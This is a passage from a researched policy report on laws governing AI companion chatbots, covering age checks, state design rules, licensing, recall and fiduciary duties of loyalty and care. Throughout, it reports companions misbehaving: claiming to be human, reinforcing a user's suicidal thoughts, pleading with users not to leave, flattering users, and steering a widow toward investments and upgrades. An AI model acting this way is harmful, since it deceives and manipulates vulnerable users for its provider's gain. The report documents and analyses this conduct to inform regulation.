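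The GUARD Act was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June. The House passed its own online child-safety package that month, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) called the future of federal regulation unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four other proposals, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

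### What earlier age checks changed

Most American age gates for chatbots don't start until 2027, so their effects can't be measured yet. The nearest precedents are Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, and Britain's age checks for pornography and other harmful content, which began in July 2025.

Australia's government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a legal duty can make large companies act quickly. But the number of children kept off the platforms may be smaller, because one child may have several accounts, and a child who loses one may open another with a false birth date or use a parent's. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone slept better or saw more of their friends.

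In Britain, apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, became the most downloaded on Apple's App Store within days of the age checks taking effect. Some of those users were probably children, but others were probably adults who didn't want to show a document to a pornography site, so the downloads indicate resistance to the checks but don't measure how many children got past them. New York's chatbot law covers anyone physically in the state, even if a VPN makes them appear to be elsewhere, but a provider may have no way of knowing where they really are.

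Age checks can also expose the personal data of people who comply with them. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held to review age appeals. Deletion rules like New York's should reduce this risk if companies follow them. A leak from a companion app could be worse, because it might link a named person to months of intimate conversation.

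ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are copying ineffective methods from social media, and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. The evidence above supports part of this criticism, since evasion and privacy risks are real, but it doesn't show that age gates are useless. A check that stops half of the 13-year-olds who would otherwise use a risky product may be worth having. Parental controls also have a weakness, because they need an attentive parent.

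### Whom the line misses

An age gate would not protect the widow, since any of these methods would recognise her as an adult. If she refused the check in New York, she would lose the app's emotional appeals and its memory of her husband. But the provider would have a strong incentive to ask her again, and she would have good reason to agree, because passing would bring back the companion she knows.

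Adults make up many of the known victims, including Thongbue Wongbandue and most of the people in the California suits of November 2025. Fraser and colleagues add a Belgian father who died after a companion on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and Jaswant Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a Replika chatbot. They also calculate from OpenAI's figures that people have more than a million suicide-related conversations with ChatGPT each week. The figure isn't broken down by age, but most of ChatGPT's users are probably adults.

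Fraser and colleagues treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences at some times and in some relationships, not as a defect of certain people. On this view, age is a poor guide to who needs help. A bereaved woman may be more vulnerable in the month after a funeral than she was at 16, and less vulnerable again two years later. An age check can't detect these changes because it doesn't take her circumstances into account.

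The main experiments on attachment and persuasion found substantial effects in adults. They didn't compare adults with children, so they can't establish that children are affected more, and they offer little help in deciding where to set an age limit. The case for treating children differently rests instead on what people know about growing up. Fraser and colleagues note that young people may be highly impressionable, and that long exposure to artificial intimacy could impair their ability to form relationships.

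### The case for a crude line

Defenders of age limits can accept all of this and still prefer a birth date, which a company can check and a court can verify, to a judgement that someone is "emotionally dependent". The law already uses age to decide who may sign a contract or buy alcohol, even though some 17-year-olds are wiser than some 30-year-olds. With an age limit, a provider knows in advance what it must do, and an age signal from an operating system costs very little per user. Children also have less experience than adults, and most can't sue without an adult's help.

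A more accurate line could also be more intrusive. A provider would have to look for signs of grief and isolation to identify the widow, and then treat her differently as a result. Many adults would find that more insulting than taking a selfie to prove their age. But providers are already expected to infer age from conversations under Colorado's draft, which weakens this objection. A system that can infer that a user is in tenth grade can probably also infer that a user's husband has just died. The draft's age categories separate adults under 25 from older adults but include no category for the elderly.

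A cheap, inaccurate age check is much easier to defend when it switches off a few features than when it shuts people out. Under New York's law, an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor gets a less flattering chatbot until she proves her age, while under the GUARD Act she would get no companion. Minors also lose less when only some features are restricted, since a 17-year-old without persistent memory can still ask for help with an essay.

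California's option of protecting every user would remove the need for an age line, and it is the only one of these state rules that would cover the widow without the provider first asking her age. The app's long-term memory would be off by default, she would have a two-hour daily limit, and the provider would have to take reasonable measures to stop the app from presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. But a provider has little commercial reason to choose this option, because it would have to restrict its adult customers in the same way, including those who pay for a companion that remembers them.

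## What do mandated design rules and licensing require of providers?

Design rules govern how a companion chatbot behaves in conversation, so they could protect older adults as well as teenagers, whereas an age check determines who may use the chatbot. American states have passed many design rules since 2025, but none of the twelve companion-chatbot laws in the September 2026 count requires a licence.

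### What the twelve state laws have in common

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve laws require the provider to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to keep a protocol for detecting suicidal talk and referring the user to help. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also protect minors, usually against sexual content, rewards for continued use, and messages that discourage a child from turning to adults. JCOTS, which counted chatbot laws more broadly, found that 16 states had passed one by the end of July.

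| State | In force | Chatbots covered | What sets the law apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law) | Yes | Those that sustain a relationship | No special rules for minors |
| California (2025 law) | Yes | Those that sustain a relationship | Several other states copied its structure |
| Hawaii | Yes | Those that sustain a relationship | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Any that simulate conversation | Chatbots may not pose as health professionals, dietitians or lawyers |
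| Connecticut | 2027 | Any that simulate conversation | Providers may not offer minors a chatbot capable of listed harms |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Any that simulate conversation | The wide coverage itself |
| Georgia | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Further steps for users who show repeated signs of crisis |
| Oregon | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Clinical best practice must guide those further steps |
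| Rhode Island | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | No special rules for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Those that sustain a relationship | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to operate an AI companion without a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal talk. The state can therefore act against a company that has no protocol before any user is harmed. Acting against a company with a poor protocol is harder because "reasonable efforts" sets no success rate, so the statute leaves unclear whether a chatbot that discourages self-harm about half the time is good enough.

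Colorado's attorney general is defining some of that state's terms through regulations. JCOTS warns that other states often have no technical agency to settle what such phrases mean, and that attorneys general have too few staff. Oregon's law is more concrete. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given crisis contacts, the provider must intervene further and use clinical expertise to decide how.

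### Assessments, capabilities and banned features

California, Connecticut and New York have gone well beyond the common rules, each with a different kind of requirement.

California's Adam's Law regulates the provider's process. Its pre-release assessment must cover physical or financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Eichen and Leong explain that the operator must also describe what it did to reduce those risks and publish a child safety policy. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

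The operator assesses its own product, and no official has to approve the release. The independent audit checks whether the company is complying with the law, not whether the chatbot is safe. But the assessment makes a company look for harms it might otherwise prefer not to find, which fills a gap that liability leaves.

Connecticut bars providers from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The state need not show that any such interaction took place. Read strictly, the rule could exclude almost every chatbot because, as JCOTS notes, users can prompt even well-trained models to misbehave. Much will depend on how courts read "reasonably foreseeable". A harm that appears only after an hour of deliberate trickery might not count, but one that appears when a sad child talks normally should.

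New York's second law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), signed in October 2026, bars a companion from telling a minor that it is human or has a personal relationship with them. It also may not flatter them, ask unprompted questions about their feelings, or encourage secrecy or isolation. The attorney general can ban further features by regulation.

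These bans fit the experimental evidence better than California's memory default does. In the British trial, warmth increased attachment, while memory mostly made no difference. Switching memory off may still protect a child's privacy or limit what the provider knows about her.

Banning a list of features can also produce odd results. New York bans output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion even if the user asks for it, so a 16-year-old who wants to know which of her two poems is better may get only a description of both. The law also bars a companion chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this could stop it from detecting that a boy has mentioned suicide three days in a row, a pattern of the kind that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon want providers to act on. The attorney general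 could probably fix this by regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### Who can sue under New York's laws

New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), the enforcement clause of the state's 2025 law, gives only the attorney general the power to sue, though published accounts disagree about whether an injured user can sue too. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day and can act against an operator that is "about to" break the law. The penalties go into a suicide prevention fund.

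The confusion may come from an earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025). It would have let people sue if a violation led them to injure themselves, or led someone else to harm them physically or financially. The enacted clause contains no such right. Fraser and colleagues' description of early statutes as relying on victims' lawsuits therefore fits California better than New York. An injured New Yorker can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and could cite a missing protocol as evidence of carelessness.

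The 2026 law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can order a company to give up its profits and destroy algorithms that it trained on unlawfully obtained data. It can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid paying, which helps when a small app company has no assets.

These are strong remedies, but they matter only if someone uses them. In Shavell's terms, when only one office can enforce a rule, enforcement depends on whether that office has the money and staff to act rather than on whether a victim sues.

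### Do reminders weaken attachment?

New York requires the opening notice that the user is not talking to a human only once a day, and the next notice only after three hours of continued conversation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The widow could talk to her companion for forty minutes every evening and never see the second notice.

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, thinks this kind of rule addresses the lesser danger. Some people do mistake a chatbot for a human, but she told the university's *The Law of Attachment* that "the bigger danger" is that people attach to AI companions as they attach to other humans.

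The nearest experimental evidence concerns persuasive messages rather than relationships. Columbia's Sandra Matz found that people who knew an AI had written a personalised message were as likely to be persuaded as those who thought a human had written it. None of the attachment trials described earlier randomly assigned people to see reminders, so the effect of reminders on attachment is still largely unknown.

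A notice can also fail people who are confused. Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real, although Reuters reported that the chat carried a notice saying AI generated the messages and some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. Washington's rule, which stops chatbots from telling any user they are human, would have addressed that conversation more directly than a notice the chatbot could contradict.

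JCOTS recommends a disclosure that stays visible throughout the conversation and break reminders every two hours for all users. It also suggests a default version with limited sycophancy and no simulated empathy, and adults could change these settings through an account. The default seems more likely than a notice to affect attachment because it would change the conversation itself.

### A right to leave

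Article 18 of the draft rules that China published in December 2025, which Asia Times quotes, said that providers of emotional companionship must offer convenient ways to exit and "shall not prevent users from voluntarily exiting". The service had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by button, keyword or other means. If a user said "I think I'll log off now" and the companion pleaded with them to stay, it would probably have broken this rule.

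JCOTS proposes a similar ban for all users in Virginia, covering designs that make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. An exit rule is unusually easy to check, because a regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of simulated goodbyes every month. Compliance also looks easy, since one app in that audit never pressed users to stay.

The benefit may be small, however, because the pleas delayed people only briefly. An exit rule also does nothing for a user who doesn't want to leave.

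### What a licence could cover

A license can apply to a product, a firm or a professional role. The choice determines who does the testing and what a provider loses if the state revokes the license.

| What the state licenses | Familiar example | Who tests | What losing the licence would mean for a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Medical devices | The maker runs tests and a regulator reviews them | The provider withdraws that chatbot until it fixes the fault |
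| A firm | Day-care centres | Public inspectors | The provider can't run any companion service |
| A professional role | Psychotherapists | A licensing board | The chatbot can't offer therapy, but can still chat |

Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers is a variation on the professional model. It would raise standards among the people who build chatbots, but suspending an engineer wouldn't take a harmful chatbot off the market.

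States have gone furthest in regulating chatbots that take on a professional role. Besides the companion laws, at least eight states have passed laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots. Nevada, Utah and Illinois came first, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. These laws restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as mental-health professionals or as able to provide licensed care. Connecticut's companion law also bars providers from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably offer mental-health services, with narrow exceptions.

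Older licensing laws can also apply to chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over "Emilie", a character that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. The case concerns the unlicensed practice of medicine, so the state doesn't have to show that a patient was injured.

### The case from family law

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington argues that the state already acts as a gatekeeper in close relationships where one side is vulnerable. Foster and adoptive parents need training and approval, and therapists must meet professional standards whatever the age of their patients. Chatbots marketed for therapy face no comparable check. She would require companies to show, before marketing such a chatbot, that evidence supports the treatment, and would bar the chatbot from romantic or sexual exchanges.

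Her distinction between friends and professionals limits the rule's scope. The law regulates a person who sells help as an expert, but not a relative who listens to someone's troubles. She writes that therapy bots "are not friends, they are therapists."

This is a good argument for licensing therapy bots but a weaker one for licensing companions. Huntington acknowledges that family law does not regulate friendship and that a companion may resemble a friend more than a spouse or parent. For adults, she thinks lighter measures such as warning labels may be appropriate. But unlike a human friend, a companion is run by a company that earns more when the friendship deepens.

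Licensing the role of therapist misses most people who use AI for emotional support, because they turn to general assistants, which needn't call themselves therapists. In a survey by the American Psychological Association that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists said that patients had used chatbots as an additional mental-health professional.

For the widow, the relevant profession is finance. Selling investment advice generally requires registration in the United States, and recommending a partner's product to a particular customer looks much more like a licensed activity than asking how she slept. A regulator could bar companion apps from recommending investments without the necessary permission, and wouldn't need to judge the friendship to do so.

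Governments can also set conditions when they buy. New York's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older people for free. The programme began as a pilot of about 900 devices, and Huntington reports that it now has a permanent budget line of $700,000. A state that pays for companions could require that they be easy to stop using, make no sales pitches and undergo independent testing, without having to license providers.

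### Approval before release, and recall afterwards

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, proposes a system much closer to drug regulation. Before release, a company would have to show that its AI companion stays within safety limits, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

The main legal obstacle is the current definition of a medical device. American regulators treat software as a device only if its maker intends it to serve a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, or to affect the body. A companion for lonely people can avoid review if its maker claims no medical benefit. Bernstein would replace this test of intent with one based on actual effects on health. She cites the March 2026 verdict, in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor, as a sign that courts now accept that consumer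 software can harm health.

Bernstein considers recall more urgent than approval, because approval can't deal with companions that people already use. No agency now has the authority to recall a companion chatbot. She suggests giving it to the FDA, the FTC or a new body, and would require companies to report harmful effects and changes in how long people spend with their companions. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but she argues that makers cooperate because the regulator could force them to.

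A provider could recall software by disabling a harmful feature remotely, without asking users to do anything, much as carmakers already repair some vehicles with remote updates. But users may experience a change to a companion as the loss of someone. Bernstein notes that people in intimate relationships with companions have reacted with great distress when an update changed the character. She takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is also a reason to phase in a recall and offer support to the people it affects.

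Bernstein argues that proposals to keep minors away from AI companions are really recalls, because a redesigned product can return. This fits New York's law fairly well, since a provider that removes the listed features can go on serving teenagers. It fits the federal GUARD Act less well, because a company could not regain permission to serve minors by proving that its companion was safe. A recall also normally responds to a defect found in a particular product.

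### Nobody has agreed on a safety test

An approval system needs a test that a product can pass or fail. JCOTS found no independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots. Examiners could easily test some behaviour by simulating users in crisis, saying goodbye, asking the chatbot whether it is human, or scoring its warmth as Kirk and colleagues did for 100 models.

Relational harm is much harder to test for. Even the large British trial detected no effect on depression or loneliness over four weeks. If a regulator demanded proof that a product does no harm over a year, hardly anyone could supply it, even for products that may help people. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would commission a four-year study of chatbots and children's mental health. The study might answer the question, but mostly for models that companies had long since replaced.

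A regulator could therefore approve companion apps now based on their conduct and monitor users for dependence after release. This system would catch an app that coaches self-harm but could miss a pleasant one that slowly isolates its users.

### The product keeps changing

A chatbot can change overnight, unlike an approved drug, whose formula stays the same. Bernstein says that AI systems modify themselves by learning from new data, but the bigger changes usually come from the provider, which replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or adds memory. She also cites OpenAI's changes to how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, which she attributes to competition rather than clinical evidence.

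Requiring fresh approval for every update might lead providers to delay safety repairs, but if no updates needed approval, the original approval would soon be out of date. Adam's Law requires a new assessment only for a "substantially modified" chatbot. However, a small edit to a companion's instructions can completely change its manner, so the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect. It would be better to repeat a standard set of tests after each update and use the results to decide whether a review is needed. Software could run much of the testing.

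### Who can afford the rules, and who writes them

Drug approval takes years, and a large company can withstand that delay more easily than a new one. Licensing could therefore protect the biggest providers from competitors, including those with safer designs. Bernstein replies that safety is already a disadvantage in the market, because a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to one that doesn't. A common minimum standard would remove that disadvantage.

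Her premise is plausible, but in the goodbye experiments manipulative replies also made people more inclined to quit the app. If manipulation drives customers away, some providers have a commercial reason to drop it even without a rule. Lighter duties for small firms would help new entrants, but small companion apps are also the least able to pay damages.

Large companies are already influencing the rules. *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 Transformer news report, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled Oregon's new law but were gentler on companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could have covered popular Meta and Google products. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue and narrowed when a provider had to treat a user as a child. Google supported the bills in Hawaii,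 Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing.

Similar wording doesn't prove that a company wrote the bills, since states often copy one another. A vice president of Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He also objected that some child-protection wording could push companies into intrusive age checks. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, since Hawaii's final law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

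In California, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the 2025 law after industry representatives obtained exemptions for smart speakers and video games, according to JCOTS. JCOTS recommends making companies earn exemptions, either by showing in a risk assessment that a chatbot is safe or by designing it to prevent long relationships, for example by keeping no memory between conversations. This would take more work to administer than a list of exempt products, but a company couldn't qualify just by putting its companion inside a game.

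### Could federal law override the states?

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress had passed no chatbot law by late October 2026, so the state rules stand unless a court strikes them down.

A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order doesn't have the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or free speech.

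The order has still affected what states do. It exempts "child safety protections", and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. Adults, including the widow, therefore lack protection partly because states considered the risk of federal litigation, not because they found that adults are safe.

Among the bills in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act poses the clearest threat to state law because it would block states from legislating on the matters it covers. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, suggest a break after three hours and refer children in crisis to a hotline. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes federal rules about as strict, with disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on game-like rewards and a protocol for questions about self-harm.

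A federal law of this kind would protect children in states that have no chatbot rules, but it could weaken the stricter rules in California, Connecticut and New York. Courts would then have to decide whether New York's ban on flattering a child covers the same matter as a federal duty to suggest a break.

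## Can the law act on the imbalance itself through a standing duty?

Chatbot laws mostly list features to ban, reminders to show and steps to take in a crisis. A standing duty is a general requirement, such as "take reasonable care", that binds the provider from the first conversation. A court or regulator decides afterwards whether the provider met it. Supporters hope such a duty can address the provider's power over users, which a list of harms and features may miss.

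### Harm rules and power rules

A harm rule penalises a powerful party for injuring a weaker one. A power rule limits the capacity to injure, even if the powerful party has never misused it. Competition law has both: an authority can fine a dominant company for abusing its position, and can block a merger that would create a dominant company. For companion apps, a harm rule would make the provider compensate a user whom the app had talked into a ruinous investment. A power rule might stop the app from storing her bank balance, or stop the provider from selling investments through it.

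Power rules are useful where harm rules can't work, for instance because victims don't notice the injury or can't trace it to the chatbot. They can also support harm rules, because a provider with fewer ways to steer its users causes fewer injuries for courts to detect.

Power rules have drawbacks too. They tend to be overbroad, restricting people who would never have abused their power. Legislators may pass them mainly to express disapproval. Such rules also give officials more discretion, since a rule that almost everyone breaks lets a prosecutor choose whom to pursue. Connecticut's ban on offering minors a chatbot "capable of" harmful interactions comes close to a power rule and, read strictly, shares this weakness.

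A rule meant to limit a provider's power can also target the wrong kind of power. California's memory default limits what a provider knows about a child but not how warm its AI companion is, and warmth seems to matter more for attachment.

### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues sort current measures into three groups: "locks and blocks", relational measures such as reminders or moving a distressed user to a less emotive model, and accountability measures such as annual reports to a regulator. They want every regime to use all three, but think even the full set would leave the provider's power untouched. They argue that companies keep the gains from users' attachment while users, families and public services bear the costs, much as with pollution.

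Their remedy is a general duty on companion chatbot providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They base it on a principle found in employment, consumer and other areas of law, that a party who benefits from another person's reliance owes that person more. They only sketch the duty and leave the full theory for later work.

The proposal combines a duty of care, which concerns how hard the provider tries to prevent harm, with a duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests it serves. A provider could be careful but disloyal if it ran an excellent suicide protocol but timed its offers of paid upgrades for the evenings when users sound loneliest.

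The care half resembles negligence law, which already applies to chatbots. Putting it in a statute would mainly let a regulator act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Australia is trying this. In *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, the Australian Government commits to requiring reasonable steps against foreseeable online harms, and its issues paper (2026) applies the duty to many generative AI services, including chatbots. The government published a draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, on 8 September and planned to introduce the bill to parliament before the end of the year. According to ACS's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*, chatbots would have to shield users from potentially addictive design, with fines of up to A$109.2 million.

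The draft departs from what Fraser and colleagues recommend. They praised Australia's existing code as the most balanced regime they studied, and they want a general duty to supplement specific rules, not replace them. But the new regime would replace the existing industry codes and standards, according to *Digital duty of care* (2026), a note by the law firm Mallesons. Unless new rules fill the gap, a broader and less definite obligation would replace the risk-based age checks described earlier.

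### Treating the provider as a fiduciary

The loyalty half of the duty has an older model in the fiduciary, someone such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor whom the law requires to serve the interests of a person who has to trust them. Balkin (2015), an American constitutional lawyer, proposed that many online companies should count as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies encourage trust from people who can't easily monitor them. They keep their operations secret, so people can't see how they will use what they collect. Balkin thought the companies' duties might be narrower than a doctor's, depending on the kind of trust each business encourages.

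In his later restatement, summarized in the blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020), he puts more weight on dependence, arguing that companies use people's data to predict and control what they do, and also sell others access to them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog identify the wrong as self-dealing, in which a company exploits the people who trust it for its own gain.

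Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to AI assistants. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty on design. It argues that a chatbot that behaves like an attentive adviser invites users to treat it as one, so its maker should accept an adviser's obligations. Erickson also answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody owes duties on a tool's behalf. He places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.

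Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a more exact test for when a provider owes a fiduciary duty. The provider must have continuing control over matters central to the user's welfare, the user must be unable to protect herself adequately, and her reliance must grow over time. The provider must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, since an employer has control over a worker without being a fiduciary. Lange argues that a provider makes this undertaking through the behaviour of a companion designed to express constancy and concern, even if the terms of service deny it. The provider of a general assistant can also qualify if someone has used the assistant for months and entrusted it with personal details. A model that users run on their own computers falls outside his account.

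Once the test is met, Lange derives four duties. The table applies them to a companion app.

| Duty | What it requires of the provider | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Putting users' interests ahead of its own | Keeping a manipulative character because it raises renewals |
| Care | Looking for harm that users can't see for themselves, and acting on it | Never checking whether long-term users are losing touch with friends |
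| Candour | Telling users what they need to know, including about later changes | A companion that promises to be there forever on a service that may close |
| Good faith | Using its control only for purposes that users signed up for | Making every companion sterner because the company thinks users need it |

If one firm trains the model and another runs the app, each owes duties for the part it controls. This would help identify the responsible company.

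### What loyalty would forbid

Suppose a provider tests two versions of a companion AI and chooses the second, which raises the average session from 40 minutes to 50. A harm rule applies only once someone proves an injury, and most design rules apply only if that version contains a listed feature. Under a duty of loyalty, the main issue is why the provider chose it.

Longer sessions alone are not a breach, since people may stay longer because a chatbot is more useful. Lange distinguishes among the measures a company might follow. Signals that track benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, and relying on them is at first a matter of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict, because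 the company is judging its product by its own gain.

If a provider found the British trial's pattern of wanting without liking in its own data, and still set its product's warmth to maximise return visits, it would be serving itself. An outsider who saw only the product would have trouble telling this provider from one that had chosen the same setting in good faith.

Someone can breach a duty of loyalty without causing harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. This removes much of the difficulty that regulators face elsewhere, since nobody would have to show that a design caused depression. But the law could also condemn a company whose product hurt nobody, which is the same overbreadth found in power rules.

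Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary must first try to remove the conflict. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement, and if she can't do that either, she must stop the activity. A provider could remove the conflict over the widow's $40,000 by refusing commissions, but it can't so easily remove its interest in keeping subscribers. Lange proposes neutralising that interest by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the chatbot's behaviour, with records of design decisions and independent review.

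Lange doubts that this would be enough for a commercial chatbot, because companies often train it on the same signals that measure engagement, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives. If engineers can't separate the chatbot's training from the pursuit of engagement, Lange concludes, the conflicted activity must end. He also says that loyalty permits a commercial interest in engagement as long as it doesn't override the user's interests. A court would have to draw that line, and the cost to the industry depends heavily on where it falls.

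Erickson relies more on disclosure. In his example, a chatbot whose maker takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asks about small-business loans. Where disclosure isn't enough, the chatbot could refuse to advise. Disclosing the commission to the widow would have made the recommendation more honest, but she might well have followed it anyway, since she took the app for a friend. Removing the conflict, as Lange prefers, would protect her better. She also wouldn't have to show that the investment was bad, or that it called for the kind of explanation undue-influence law requires.

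A claim over the $9,000 would be harder. A duty of loyalty doesn't forbid selling upgrades, so the claim would depend on how the app chose the timing and wording of each offer.

### Loyalty to whose idea of the user's good?

Richards and Hartzog raise the basic difficulty that loyalty might mean either doing what people ask or doing what is best for them. The widow asks for her companion every evening. A provider that limited her hours because it thought she would be better off might be right, but it would be overruling her.

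Erickson would let a chatbot refuse to help with serious harms such as self-harm, while still answering questions about vaping. He admits that the boundary needs case-by-case judgement. Lange's duty of good faith protects the user's choice more strongly. Under it, a provider may change a companion to comply with the law or to protect children, as long as it tells users. If it makes a change based on its own view of what is good for adults who signed up for something else, it needs a stronger justification and should, where possible, offer a setting that lets them choose. Abrupt changes can harm users. After one undisclosed update to Replika, the share of mental-health posts in its user community rose about fivefold.

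A provider that made its companions less warm after reading the British trial would reduce attachment, which most critics want. But the trial found no effect on depression or loneliness, so the provider might struggle to justify the change to users who liked the old version.

The duty of care creates another conflict, because it would enlarge one part of the imbalance it is meant to correct. Lange reads the duty as an obligation to know, which a provider breaches if it could detect a slow-building harm and doesn't look. The obligation would also rule out designing a system to keep the company from finding out about such harm. But to notice spending that climbs after a bereavement, a provider has to monitor bereaved users more closely, and Lange acknowledges that the obligation to know is a form of power over users.

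### Can a company serve its users and its shareholders?

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known attack on Balkin's proposal. Khan and Pozen argue that directors of a public company such as Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. In their summary for a symposium, they doubt that anyone could resolve this conflict in the users' favour without dismantling a business that runs on targeted advertising. So the duty would either clash with company law or be weakened until it changed little.

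Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that critics of Balkin's proposal have confused directors with the company. Company law places duties on directors, while the proposal would place duties on the company. Directors must keep the company within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, obeying it would be part of their job. American courts also rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. Tuch cites a scholar who knows of only one case outside takeover battles in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise profits, the Michigan decision against Henry Ford in 1919. Asset managers such as BlackRock already owe duties to clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

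On the legal point, Tuch has the better argument. The economic point still holds, because a company may profit from breaking a duty that the law permits it to obey. Shavell's model applies here too, so the company will comply if it expects to pay for disloyalty. Tuch concedes that strict duties could force major changes in how digital companies earn money, but he thinks such changes might be desirable and that Khan and Pozen should welcome them.

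Some of their other objections fit chatbots less well than Facebook. They pointed out that Facebook provides access to a network and gives no individual judgement. A companion, however, responds to one person's troubles and invites her to confide in it. Companion apps also earn money from subscriptions and upgrades, so they depend less on advertisers, but the provider still has an interest in selling her more than she would want on reflection.

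Their objection about consent applies fully to companion AI. People who hire a lawyer broadly understand the arrangement, but surveys found that more than two-thirds of Facebook users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. Users of a companion are unlikely to know which signals its maker trained it on.

Khan and Pozen's deepest worry is the political effect of calling platforms fiduciaries, which they fear encourages an "enervating complacency" about the platforms' power and makes bolder measures, such as breaking up companies, less likely. Lange offers his account as a complement to regulation and competition policy, and warns that companies could adopt his measures only for show. Fiduciary duties do leave the provider with its data, its control over the character and its knowledge of the user. They regulate how it uses that power, so they act on the power itself less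 directly than a limit on what it may store or sell would.

Balkin expected that, because of the fiduciary label, US courts would accept such duties under the First Amendment more readily than other privacy rules. Khan and Pozen think this is probably an illusion.

### Is an open duty too vague to enforce?

A duty to act in users' best interests doesn't specify how warm a companion may be. As Kolstad and colleagues showed for negligence, firms that can't predict the standard may spend too little or too much on care. Mallesons notes concern that the breadth of Australia's duty could discourage lawful expression.

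Britain set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms. Fraser and colleagues say that pressure for certainty turned it into a set of fairly specific rules, and that companies that follow them gain protection from liability. This tells companies what they must do, but the duty doesn't cover harms the rules leave out, and slow dependence on a chatbot is easy to leave out.

Fraser and colleagues would have regulators and industry write guidance together and keep revising it, but following the guidance would not be enough by itself to satisfy the duty. Established legal ideas such as reasonableness and unconscionability would limit the duty's scope. This approach keeps the duty flexible but sacrifices some certainty, and companies will press for the protection they got in Britain. As a compromise, compliance with the guidance could count as evidence of care, which a regulator could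 rebut by showing that the company knew of a harm the guidance missed.

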